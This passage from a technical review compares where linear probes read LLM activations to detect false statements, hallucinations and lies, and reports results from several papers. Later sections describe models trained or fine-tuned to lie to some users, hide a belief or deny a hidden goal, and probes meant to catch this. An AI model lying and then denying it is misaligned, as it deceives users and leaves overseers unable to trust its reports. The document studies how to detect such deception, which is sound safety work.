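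The method has three labels: true, false and neither. The "neither" statements are about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." The researchers train a separate probe for each label. For the "true" probe, true statements are the positive bags and all others are negative. Training has three stages:

1. **Fit a first classifier to bags.** This is a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that tries to leave a wide margin between the two groups. Every token in a negative bag should score −1 or lower. A positive bag has to meet only one condition, which applies to its average. If one of its T tokens scores +1 and the rest score −1, the average is (2 − T)/T, and this is the minimum the method asks for. For nine tokens it is −0.78. The classifier can violate these conditions at a cost.
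2. **Relabel the tokens.** The first classifier scores every token in the positive bags. A token becomes a positive example if its score is among the highest and it also lies in the part of the statement that settles the claim. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia." that part is "Latvia" and the full stop. All other tokens become negative examples. A parameter sets the share of tokens that count as high-scoring.
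3. **Fit the final classifier to tokens.** An ordinary SVM now learns from the relabelled tokens, without regard to which bag they came from.

The researchers then combine the three probes into one set of probabilities and apply conformal prediction, which uses separate labelled data to give each statement a set of possible labels. On average, this set contains the right label at least 90% of the time. If the set does not contain exactly one label, the probe abstains.

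The first stage allows for dilution. It assumes that a true statement's average score will be low, and requires only that it be slightly higher than it would be if no token carried the signal. The negative bags are just as important. They include many sentences that begin with "The city of", so the classifier learns to give such openings low scores. In the examples that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad show, the finished probes do not respond until the country name.

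### How much of the advantage comes from position?

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested the method on 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters and three sets of statements, about cities, medicines and word definitions. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every prediction is right, 0 for random guessing and −1 if predictions are reversed. The table gives averages of their results over the models. (The SVM's average for cities covers 15 models.)

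| Probe and reading | Statements counted | Cities | Medicines | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference probe, last token | All | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Three-label SVM, last token | All | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| sAwMIL, last token | Without abstentions | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| sAwMIL, all tokens | Without abstentions | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| sAwMIL | All | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

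Token position cannot explain most of the large gap between the mean-difference probe and sAwMIL, because the three-label SVM reads the same last token as the mean-difference probe and closes nearly the whole gap. The mean-difference probe was trained only on true and false statements, and it tends to confidently classify statements about invented cities as one or the other, which this test counts as errors. The SVM was trained on examples of all three labels, but it is also a different kind of classifier, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

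The remaining difference, between the SVM and sAwMIL, is smaller. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report that sAwMIL does better in 46 of 48 combinations of model and dataset, and they take this as support for the view that truth signals often appear before the last token. But sAwMIL's scores leave out the statements on which it abstained, while the SVM must classify every statement. When all statements are counted, sAwMIL's averages fall slightly below the SVM's on all three datasets. Abstaining on doubtful cases is useful in practice, but a last-token probe could also be allowed to abstain.

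Abstention also affects the results on new topics. A sAwMIL probe trained on cities averages 0.82 on the other two datasets when abstentions are excluded and 0.63 when all statements are included. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad find that sAwMIL transfers better than the SVM, but that comparison has the same imbalance.

The two middle rows for sAwMIL are the cleanest test of reading position, because they use the same trained probe and differ only in which tokens it reads. The scores are almost identical in every model. So the probe doesn't need to be told which token to read in these statements, as its designers intended. It also gains nothing from the earlier tokens when the last one is available. Whatever the country name reveals about truth still seems to be readable at the last token.

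Other probes do much worse when they read all tokens. On cities, the SVM drops from about 0.97 to between 0.40 and 0.88 in the seven models without chat tuning, and the mean-difference probe drops to between 0 and 0.31. But Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained these probes only at the last token and then took the highest score among all tokens, the same mismatch as in the maximum-pooling test of Sadeghi and Becker. The drops are therefore weaker evidence for multiple-instance training than they seem. They show that a probe must be trained on the kinds of token it will score, but a simpler method might do this too, such as an ordinary SVM with early tokens added as negative examples.

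The method also uses some information about position during training. In the relabelling stage, the researchers specify which part of each statement settles the claim, which they can do because they built the statements from fixed patterns. The trained probe no longer needs this information, but anyone training it on ordinary text would have to mark the decisive words first or do without that step.

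Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also used the probes to change the model's predictions. They shifted the activation just before the country name along each probe's direction and measured how much more this affected the correct ending than a random one. The standardized effect was 0.44 for sAwMIL, 0.33 for the SVM and 0.16 for the mean-difference probe. The method of Bürger and colleagues, which also learns at the last token, reached 0.41, so a probe evidently doesn't need to learn from all tokens to find a direction that influences the model.

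A fair test of position would train three probes with the same classifier, labels and statements: one at the full stop, one at the word that completes the claim and one on both. Neither paper includes this test. In their statements and answers, the words that determine whether the claim is true also tend to come near the end, which favours the last token.

For short statements with a known ending, a single reading at the full stop is still the sensible choice. It is simpler than sAwMIL and about as accurate when both have to answer every time. Mean pooling over the whole statement adds little, since most of the words come before the claim is complete. If the claim can appear anywhere in a text, as it often does in a model's own answers, a probe trained only on full stops is unsuitable for scanning every word. Its training data should also include tokens before and after the claim, labelled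 as neither true nor false.

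## Where should a probe read when the model writes an answer?

Suppose someone asks a chat model for the capital of Australia, and it replies, "The capital of Australia is Sydney, which has a famous opera house. Let me know if you have any other questions!" The answer is wrong, the remark about the opera house is true, and the closing sentence makes no factual claim.

In a short prepared statement, the full stop usually comes right after the word that determines whether the claim is true, but here the exclamation mark comes eighteen tokens after "Sydney", if each word is one token. A stock closing phrase like this one can follow a right answer as easily as a wrong one. Even if the activation at the last token did encode a judgement of truth, it would be unclear which claim the judgement was about.

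| Position | In the example | When the activation exists | What the researcher has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | The token just before "The" | Before the model writes anything | Only the prompt |
| Exact answer tokens | "Sydney" | Partway through the reply | Which words state the answer |
| Second-last token | The exclamation mark | At the end of the reply | Where the reply ends |
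| Last token | The end-of-sequence marker | After the reply | Where the reply ends, and whether the software keeps the marker |
| All response tokens | "The" to the exclamation mark | Throughout the reply | Where the reply begins and ends |

The model ends its reply with a special token called the end-of-sequence marker. If the software drops this token, the exclamation mark becomes the last token, so two papers can use different names for the same position.

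### Finding the answer inside the response

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) introduced reading at the exact answer tokens in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They define these as the tokens that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct, ignoring everything the model writes afterwards. In the reply above, changing "Sydney" to "Canberra" would make the answer correct, while changing "famous" would make no difference.

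They use this definition only to check examples by hand. To find the span automatically, they proceed as follows:

1. If the task allows only a few answers, such as "positive" and "negative", simple rules find the one that the model gave.
2. For open questions, a program searches the response for the reference answer.
3. If the reference answer is missing, a second model, Mistral-7b-Instruct, copies out the short answer. It gets up to five attempts, and its output has to appear word for word in the response.
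4. Questions without a valid span drop out of the experiment.

Orgad and colleagues then trained logistic regression probes on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using ten datasets. The models could give answers of any length. The researchers chose the layer for each position using a validation set, so a poor choice of layer should not have put the other positions at a disadvantage.

The table averages their AUROCs over the four models. "Exact answer" means the last token of the span. The final column gives the smallest and largest gains over the last token among the individual models.

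| Dataset | End of question | Second from last | Last token | Exact answer | Gain over last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| HotpotQA (several facts needed) | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.02 to 0.13 |
| HotpotQA with source passages | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.07 to 0.20 |
| Natural Questions with source passages | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.01 to 0.09 |
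| Movies (who played a role) | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.81 | −0.02 to 0.09 |
| Math (word problems) | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.13 to 0.18 |
| Winobias (whom a pronoun refers to) | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.07 to 0.32 |
| Winogrande (the same, using common sense) | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.06 to 0.18 |
| NLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.05 to 0.13 |
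| IMDB (sentiment of reviews) | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.03 to 0.15 |

Among these four positions, the exact answer had the highest or tied for highest AUROC in 37 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset. The gains were large for math and Winobias but small for Movies, where the last token did slightly better in two models.

Two other results suggest that the last token is a poor place to read. In 12 of the 40 combinations, a probe at the end of the question, before the model had written any of its answer, did better than one at the last token. For Mistral-7b on Winobias, reading just one token earlier raised the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.84.

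Within the answer span, the last token worked better than the first. This makes sense for names of several tokens, because after "New" the answer could still be "New York" or "New Delhi". Overall, the token just after the span did about as well as the last token in it. It was slightly better on Movies in all four models, and 0.03 to 0.05 worse on Winobias. This is close to comparing the final word with the full stop, a comparison that is missing for prepared statements, but here the next token may be a comma or another word.

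### Is the gain real?

The extraction procedure could inflate the results for open questions. Correct answers contain the reference answer, so the string search finds them, while wrong answers mostly go to the second model. If the second model tends to include an extra word or stop at a different place, the reading position alone indicates whether the answer is correct. Orgad and colleagues excluded responses without a valid span to avoid a related bias, but their main experiments did not use the same extraction method for right and wrong answers. This cannot explain the gain on Winobias, where there are only two possible answers and the rules apply to both. An easy check would be to repeat the trivia experiments with the second model extracting every span.

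The probe may also only be recognizing easy questions. Orgad and colleagues tested this indirectly by sampling 30 answers to each question and having the exact-answer probe pick one. Since all 30 answer the same question, the question's difficulty cannot help the probe choose between them. For Mistral-7b-Instruct on TriviaQA, the probe's picks were correct 71% of the time, compared with 63% for the model's default answer and 67% for the most frequent answer. On math, the three figures were 70%, 55% and 57%.

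The probe helped most on trivia questions where the model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer but gave a correct one at least once. It picked a correct answer to 53% of these questions, compared with 15% for a random pick. The activation at the answer therefore carries some information about that particular answer. But the benefit varies by model, and for the base version of Mistral-7b, the probe's picks on TriviaQA were no better than the default answers.

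The information is also fairly specific to the task, so reading at the right token does not by itself produce a general truth probe. When Orgad and colleagues applied a probe trained on one dataset to another, it rarely did better than a simple baseline that needs no training, which takes the lowest logit (raw next-token score) that the model gave to any exact answer token.

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) questions what a probe on answer tokens measures. Tran trained a probe to predict whether a model's first short answer was correct, using last-layer activations averaged over the answer's tokens. Tran then kept the probe fixed and sent a follow-up message asking the model to answer again. Qwen2.5-7B stayed wrong on 81 trivia items covering 80 different questions, yet the probe's score rose on 79 of those questions. Tran concludes that in this model the score is associated with the persistence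 of an answer.

This finding held for Qwen2.5-7B on held-out questions, with some support from Llama-3-8B, but it failed on held-out questions in four other models. The probe was trained only on first replies but scored second ones, so the longer context may have caused part of the increase. Tran's result is a reason to interpret the score cautiously, but Tran did not test whether reading at the exact answer works better than reading at the last token.

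### Reading before the first word

A probe at the last prompt token could warn users before the model has written anything. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han et al., 2024) compares this position with the second-last token, which it defines as the last token of the response before the end-of-sequence marker.

Their main target was semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. They sampled ten answers, grouped the ones that imply each other and computed

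H = −Σ p_k log p_k

where p_k is the share of answers in group k. If all ten answers mean Paris, H is 0. If four mean Naples, three Rome and three Berlin, H is about 1.09 with natural logarithms. A linear probe then learned to predict from one activation whether H was high or low.

These probes usually had AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95 on short answers at the second-last token, and did slightly worse before generation. When Kossen and colleagues trained probes to predict correctness instead, the two positions performed similarly on short answers. These answers averaged only about 15 characters, so the model had little room to add anything after the answer itself.

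Semantic entropy is settled before the model writes any particular answer, because it is a property of the question and the model, with all the samples drawn from the same prompt. Correctness, however, depends on which answer the model gives. If the model samples "Canberra" on one run and "Sydney" on the next, the activation at the last prompt token is the same both times, so a probe reading that token has to give both answers the same score.

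This limits how well a probe that reads before generation can do on sampled answers. Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. Even a probe that predicted these rates exactly would have an AUROC of only 0.81 over all answers. That would look respectable in a table of results, but the probe's AUROC among answers to a single question would be 0.5.

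The limit is less strict when the model always writes its most likely next token, as in the main experiments of Orgad et al. and Kossen et al. The prompt then determines the answer, so its correctness is fixed before the model starts writing.

Probes can also rely on the type of question. Kossen and colleagues saw very high AUROCs for Llama-2-7B on the biomedical dataset BioASQ, even in early layers. They suspect that the probe was recognizing yes-no questions, which have fewer possible answers and therefore lower entropy. This affected both positions, but it is more worrying before generation, when the probe has only the question as input.

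### Can a learned prompt make up for the missing answer?

Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, use the same two positions but add a few extra vectors to the input. They insert these among the token embeddings, most often at the beginning, and train them together with the probe while the language model stays fixed. The vectors work like a prompt that doesn't have to consist of words. With M vectors of length d, the method trains M × d + d + 1 numbers.

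They tested three sizes of Qwen3 on trivia, grade-school mathematics and medical multiple-choice questions. At the second-last token, the learned vectors reliably improved on a plain linear probe in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. For the 8-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA, they raised the AUROC from 0.762 to 0.856.

More surprisingly, a probe that used learned vectors and read before generation did better than a plain probe at the second-last token, again in eight of nine combinations. The two probes differ in both position and method, so this does not show that the earlier position is better. It suggests that adapting the input can help a probe more than access to the answer, at least compared with a plain probe at the end.

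The method takes much longer to train than a plain probe. Mrykhin and Malykh report that training took about 85 minutes on one GPU for the 8-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA, and 27 hours for the largest model on mathematics. The vectors at the beginning of the input change every later activation, so running the detector requires a separate pass through the model. The method also transferred poorly when they trained on two datasets and tested on the third.

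### Scoring the whole response

If nobody knows where the important claim is, a probe can score every token and combine the results. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) averages the probe's scores over the tokens of a response. Averaging suits deception if the model's activations reflect it throughout the reply, but it dilutes the signal from a single factual error. If only 2 tokens of a 50-token reply carry the signal and the noise is independent across tokens, a probe with an AUROC of 0.998 at either of those tokens falls to about 0.79 when its scores are averaged over the whole reply.

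*Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) describes a detector that learns which tokens to read. Like sAwMIL, it treats each response as a bag of tokens and needs only one label per response. Training selects the tokens that most strongly suggest an error, in both wrong and correct responses, while fitting the detector to them. The answer span therefore doesn't have to be found first.

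Long replies often contain several claims, so even an accurate single score may be of little use. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) instead looks for invented names and other entities within the text. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) label every token as the beginning of a false span, inside one, or outside one. For each token, they join activations from ten selected attention and multilayer-perceptron modules and pass them to a classifier.

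The beginnings of false spans are hard to find because they are rare. In the test data for SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, only 265 of 10,985 tokens begin a false span. A small neural network that takes one token at a time as input detected these tokens with an AUROC of 0.90. But at the threshold Gupta and Buscaldi used, it found only about 103 of the 265 (a recall of 0.39) and raised about 220 false alarms (a precision of 0.32). More complex classifiers that take the whole sequence as input raised fewer false alarms but missed more beginnings. None exceeded the small network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.35.

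The label may cause part of the difficulty. The first token of a false name is often only a fragment of it, and Orgad and colleagues also found the first token of an answer less informative than the last. A detector might do better if it waited for the end of the name and then marked the whole span.

Scores for tokens inside false spans look better, but they need to be compared with the score from flagging every token. On text by TinyLlama, the F1 score reached 0.80, but flagging every token would score 0.73 because 57% of the tokens lie inside false spans. On text by Mistral-7B, the best F1 score was only 0.46, but this result is more impressive because just 5% of the tokens lie inside false spans and flagging every token would score about 0.10.

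Accuracy is even less informative. In *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, Preiß (2025) labelled tokens with up to 96% accuracy but did not locate the false spans precisely, and attributes this to the imbalance between labels. In Gupta and Buscaldi's Mistral data, a detector that never flagged anything would be about 94% accurate.

Token labels could in principle warn users while the model is still writing, but several of Gupta and Buscaldi's classifiers also use later tokens, so they can't label a token until the model has written more text. To train any of these detectors, someone must mark the false spans in the training responses, which is much more work than grading whole answers.

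### Paying for the answer span

The evidence is strongest for reading at the exact answer tokens, but finding them takes extra work. The string search needs a reference answer, which isn't available for a new question, and if it were, checking the reply directly would be simpler. In practice, a model has to extract every span. When Orgad and colleagues had each model extract the answers from 1,000 of its own TriviaQA responses, extraction succeeded 95% to 99% of the time. This requires another model call after the response, and the system has to store the activations or recompute them. A probe for such a system should also be trained and tested on spans extracted this way.

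Controlling the answer's format is often easier than searching for the answer in the output. Mrykhin and Malykh told their models to end mathematical solutions with "Final answer:" and a number, and to give only a letter for medical questions. The second-last token is then normally part of the answer, so a probe can read there without a search. However, a required format can change how the model answers, and this approach works only for questions with one short answer.

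When the answer has no fixed format, the last exact answer token is the best default for a question with a single answer. The second-to-last token is a reasonable substitute for very short replies. Reading before generation helps decide whether to let the model answer, but the score should be reported as a forecast because it cannot distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

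## What does an added cue such as "This statement is" change?

A cue makes the last token of text the researcher supplies predictable, just as a required answer format does for a model's reply. In "The city of Paris is in France. This statement is", the probe reads the activations at the final "is", three tokens after the full stop. At that point, "true" and "false" have become likely next words.

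The cue comes after the statement, so it does not change the earlier activations. One run of the model is therefore enough to take a reading at the full stop and another at the end of the cue.

### How a verdict forms at the end of a cue

The model keeps one vector u for each token in its vocabulary. In most models, a token's score as the next word is u · n(h), where h is the activation after the last layer and n is a rescaling step. Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of these scores, which gives

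P(true) / (P(true) + P(false)) = σ((u_true − u_false) · n(h))

Apart from the rescaling, this is a linear probe with w = u_true − u_false and b = 0. A probe at the end of a cue can therefore match the model's own answer without finding anything else in the activation. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses the left-hand side as a detector. Its prompt gives six solved examples, with the letter A for "correct" and B for "incorrect". If the model gives A a probability of 0.3 and B 0.1, the statement scores 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75.

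A probe could score better at the end of a cue for two reasons. The cue may prompt the model to judge the statement, because completing "This statement is" requires a judgement, while continuing after a bare sentence rarely does. Alternatively, the probe may be reading the model's upcoming output, in which case it adds little to simply asking the model whether the statement is true.

Both explanations can be right, since the cue may prompt the model to make a judgement that the probe then reads as the model prepares its answer. The difference matters most when the model's answer is wrong or dishonest, because a probe that only reads the upcoming answer will then be wrong too.

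The practice of adding a cue grew out of question templates. The templates of Burns and colleagues included an answer, so their probe read activations after the answer rather than immediately before it. In Marks and Tegmark's patching experiment, the prompt ended before the answer, and the activations at its end already contained the model's answer.

### Turning the statement into a question

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models*, tested whether adding a question helps a probe transfer to new topics. They placed each statement inside "Does the statement '…' accurately reflect the truth?" and read the activations at the last token in LLaMA2-7B-Chat. They trained each probe on one of Azaria and Mitchell's six topics and tested it on the others. The table gives the average accuracy.

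| Probe | Layer | Bare statement | With the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference | Last | 0.557 | 0.752 |
| Small neural network | Last | 0.656 | 0.774 |
| Mean-difference | 16 | 0.517 | 0.792 |
| Small neural network | 16 | 0.577 | 0.794 |

The mean-difference probe may gain from the cue partly because of its threshold. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, this probe multiplies the activation by the truth direction and uses zero as the cutoff, without first subtracting the average activation. It could therefore misclassify a statement without the cue even if the direction ranked statements well.

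Two other results do not depend on a threshold. Zhang and colleagues computed a truth direction for each topic and compared these directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. With an earlier wording of the question, the average similarity between different topics rose from 0.46 to 0.79. Under the strictest of three grading rules, the mean-difference probe's AUROC on the model's own answers to TruthfulQA questions rose from 0.53 to 0.71.

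The question helped less when the grammar changed. For the neural network trained on affirmative statements, adding the question raised accuracy from 0.49 to 0.73 on negated statements, but only from 0.50 to 0.53 on statements joined by "or".

Adding a question mattered more than its exact wording. The mean-difference probe's accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.77 across ten wordings, compared with 0.56 for bare statements. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing the wording that puts the largest share of the activations' variance along the truth direction, and report a correlation of 0.77 between this share and accuracy. That figure appears to include the bare statement as an eleventh case. Their numbers for the ten questions alone give a correlation of about 0.56, so the share is only a rough guide to which wording will be most accurate.

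They also checked the model's answer by comparing its probabilities for "Yes" and "No", which was right only 62% of the time. They conclude that the activations contain truth information that the response does not show. But this comparison can understate the information in the response, because it classifies a statement as true whenever "Yes" is more likely than "No". A model that generally favours "Yes" would get many false statements wrong even if it ranked them below the true ones. An AUROC for the two probabilities would have shown how well the model ranked them.

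### A closing phrase after small talk

A cue can also help when a false claim lies further back in the text. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) turned 5,202 true and false statements on six topics into prepared conversations in which an assistant tells a truth or a falsehood. They wrote three short formats that end with the claim, then extended each with unrelated small talk. They tested Llama-3-8b-Instruct and Ministral-8b-Instruct-2410.

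Linear probes trained on the bare statements transferred well to the short conversations and very poorly to the longer ones. Training on a short conversation instead of statements did not fix this at any layer tested. The researchers left the test topic out of training, so the probes were always tested on a new topic as well as a new format.

They then ended every conversation, in training and in testing, with a fixed key phrase asking the model whether the conversation contains a lie. Transfer from short to long conversations improved greatly in all three formats and both models. Among the short formats, accuracy sometimes fell slightly. The phrase could improve little there because the last token already came after the claim.

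A key phrase gives every conversation the same last tokens, which removes an obvious difference between short and long ones, and it directs the model to the question of truth. To separate these effects, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens tried a control phrase with an instruction to count the letters in the conversation. It did better than no phrase but consistently worse than the key phrase about lies. The shared ending therefore seems to account for part of the gain, and the request about truth for the rest.

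The control also helps test whether the probe merely reads the model's upcoming output. A model about to count letters would not be expected to prepare "true" or "false" as its next word, so the gain from the control phrase is unlikely to come from such an answer. The additional gain from the key phrase could come from an upcoming "true" or "false", and the experiment does not include the model's own answers for comparison. The control is not entirely neutral, since counting letters also requires attention to the earlier words.

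All these accuracies depend on centring. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens subtracted the average activation for each topic within each format before applying the probe. This isolates the truth direction, but it requires a batch of similar conversations and works best when about half of them are true. If true conversations average +1 along the direction and false ones −1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, then a threshold at zero misclassifies about 2% of a balanced batch. In a batch that is 90% true, the overall average is 0.8. Subtracting it lowers the average for true conversations to +0.2, and about a third of them fall below zero. The researchers point out that their probe cannot classify a single new conversation without some other way to set the threshold.

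### Which part of the template matters?

Poulis and colleagues varied the text before and after the statement. For simple facts about cities, the truth direction from bare statements was almost perpendicular to the one from the template with "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". But directions from differently worded instructions were very similar to each other.

Poulis and colleagues also applied the bare-statement probes to the instructed activations, because a probe may still transfer when two directions have low similarity. For simple facts, AUROC dropped sharply at some layers. For statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five cities, it was consistently much lower. AUROC fell less for arithmetic probes. A probe intended for use with a cue should therefore be trained on activations collected with that cue.

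The instruction improved transfer from arithmetic to simple facts, though less than the change in direction might suggest. A probe trained on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52." had an average AUROC of 0.96 on facts about cities without the instruction and 1.0 with it. The gain was clearer for a probe trained on two-step sums, which transferred weakly from bare statements but averaged 0.96 under the instructed templates. A template that asked specifically about arithmetic helped less than general questions about correctness.

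Instructions did not always make truth easier to read. With some of them, truth became separable only in later layers, or the best score was lower than for bare statements. With "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:", a probe for three-step arithmetic had an AUROC of only 0.59 on its own task. Transfer to the harder counting tasks stayed poor with every template. The improvement also differed in the Gemma 2 models, where transfer to simple facts improved from counting instead of from arithmetic.

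Several control templates show which words produced these effects.

| Before the statement | After it | Truth direction for the same task, compared with the bare statement | Transfer from arithmetic to simple facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer:" | Very different | Better |
| "Is the following correct?" | Nothing | Very similar | Not reported |
| "Read the following sentence." | "Answer:" | Different, but less so | About the same |
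| "Green table running bright." | "Answer:" | Different, but less so | About the same |

Asking the question before the statement had little effect on the probe's direction when the probe read at the statement's full stop. The question was already in the prompt by that point, so this counts against the idea that an instruction alone makes the model represent a new kind of verdict at the full stop. The direction did change when the probe read after "Answer", even if the words before "Answer" were nonsense. Much of the geometric change therefore comes from moving the reading position and adding tokens.

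"Answer:" improved transfer when a question about correctness came first, but not after nonsense or a request to read. This fits both explanations, because only the question about correctness gives the model a judgement to make and a verdict to output. Poulis and colleagues leave the model's answers out of their analysis, so their experiments cannot show which explanation is right.

### Does the probe only read the coming answer?

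If a model answers honestly and gets 95% of the training statements right, a probe that copied its answers would also be 95% accurate. To show that the probe has learned something else, it would have to be right on the 5% of statements that the model gets wrong.

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game that fully separates the truth from the model's answer. The prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and the user is either an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the value and a rival the opposite. The probe reads the last prompt token, just before the model answers, as a cued truth probe does.

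For allies, the true value and the prescribed answer are the same, so a probe trained only on allies gets the same labels whichever one it is trained to predict. For rivals they are opposites, so a probe whose AUROC for the truth is a has an AUROC of 1 − a for the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, a probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true value on rival trials, so it ranked them almost perfectly in reverse, as a probe that tracked the model's answer would. A probe fitted on both ally and rival trials had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. Both the truth and the answer were readable just before the model answered, and the training examples determined which one the probe tracked.

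The game is much simpler than judging a factual claim. Its prompt contains the value, so the successful probe may be reading a stored copy of the input. The larger combined training set, about twice the size, could also have helped. When two other models gave rivals the same answer regardless of the value, the probes fitted on allies still had AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.97 for the truth, so a probe at this position doesn't have to follow the output. But a high score on honest data doesn't show whether a probe follows the truth or the output. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) uses the same kind of position, just before the model replies "True" or "False", for probes that predict the instructed output instead of the truth.

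One remedy is to train on examples where the same answer can be honest or false. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) append a question such as "did you lie in the last message?" and read the activation at the model's "yes" or "no". Their training data contain honest replies, lies the model then confesses, and lies it then denies, so a "no" can follow an honest reply or a lie. A probe that relied on the answer alone would miss every denied lie.

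They tested this probe on lies that models told because of a prompt, then on models they had fine-tuned to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. The probe's median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies recognized as honest) was 0.81 on the prompted lies and 0.65 on the fine-tuned models.

The probe's balanced accuracy on prompted lies should be compared with what the model's "yes" or "no" would give without a probe. Half of the prompts that asked for a lie also told the model to keep it up when challenged. If all the other lies ended in a confession and no honest reply did, reading the answer would catch half the lies and classify every honest reply correctly, for a balanced accuracy of 0.75. The probe did modestly better than that. On the trained models, it had a higher balanced accuracy than the averaged deception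 probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which uses no follow-up question and reached 0.52. But both had a median AUROC of 0.75, so the advantage there may be mostly due to where the threshold was.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison with asking. They add "Did you respond truthfully?" and write the reply themselves, once as "Yes." and once as "No." The final score is the difference between the probe's scores for the two versions. If a conversation's topic raises both scores by c, and the model's representation of its honesty moves them by t in opposite directions, the topic's effect cancels out and the difference is (c + t) − (c − t) = 2t.

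Their baseline uses no probe and is calculated as log P(No) − log P(Yes) for the model's next word after the question. This score can detect a lie even if the model always denies lying. For example, a model might give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 after honest replies and 0.90 after lies. It would answer "Yes" both times, but the odds in favour of "Yes" would be 99 to 1 after honest replies and 9 to 1 after lies.

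Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the baseline with their most flexible probe, a small transformer that reads many tokens and layers, on eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B that had learned to deny a hidden goal. The baseline's median AUROC was 0.913, and the probe's was 0.908. In another test, they used hints to push models into giving answers that the models did not give when asked neutrally. Both methods were nearly perfect for Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters or more, but the probe did better on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model and on two of the Nemotron-3 models.

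A cued probe can recover more than the model's answer probabilities, but in these tests it mostly did so for some of the weaker models. The results concern honesty about the model's own replies and may not apply to the truth of a prepared statement. The similar scores also do not prove that the probe reads the output, since two detectors can reach the same AUROC in different ways. Because the scores are similar, anyone who reports a cued probe should also report the answer probabilities for comparison.

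A follow-up question also does little when the training and test texts are already alike. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) adds "Did you respond truthfully?" and a fixed "Yes" before applying the detector. Overall, this left the detector's AUROC essentially unchanged in models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. On individual datasets, the effect ranged from none to a large improvement for Llama, and from a slight to a moderate decline for Qwen.

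A cue is therefore more useful for texts that vary in topic, length or ending than for short statements in one fixed format. Its wording should stay the same from training to use. The validation data should include enough statements that the model misclassifies to show whether the probe does better than the model's own answers. When the cue ends just before the verdict, the run that produces the activation also produces the answer probabilities needed for this comparison.

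## Does text before the statement change the reading?

Causal attention lets text before a statement change the activations at every token of the statement, which a cue at the end cannot do. The same sentence, read at its full stop in the same layer, therefore gives a different vector on its own than it does after a paragraph about geography or an instruction to lie.

A different vector doesn't always mean a different verdict. Whether an existing probe still works depends on how the activations change.

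### Shifts, rotations and new verdicts

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. Half of the statements are true. Without context, activations for true statements average (1, 0) and those for false statements average (−1, 0), with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction. A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 classifies a statement as true if the first number of its activation is positive. The table shows how this probe performs when an added context changes the activations in different ways. Recentring means subtracting the average activation in the new context from each activation in that context.

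| Effect of the context | New averages (true; false) | Accuracy of old probe | Accuracy after recentring | AUROC of old probe | AUROC of a new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0); (−1, 0) | 98% | 98% | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Adds (3, 1) to everything | (4, 1); (2, 1) | 50% | 98% | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Rotates by 60° | (0.5, 0.87); (−0.5, −0.87) | 84% | 84% | 0.92 | 0.998 |
| Rotates by 90° | (0, 1); (0, −1) | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.998 |
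| Rotates by 180° | (−1, 0); (1, 0) | 2% | 2% | 0.002 | 0.998 |
| Shrinks the gap to a fifth | (0.2, 0); (−0.2, 0) | 66% | 66% | 0.71 | 0.71 |

A shift adds the same vector to every activation. The old probe classifies every statement as true, but it still ranks them correctly, and recentring restores its accuracy. A rotation changes the truth direction. The overall average stays at (0, 0) here, so recentring changes nothing, and only a new probe helps. If the activations for true and false statements move closer together, as in the last row, a new probe doesn't help either.

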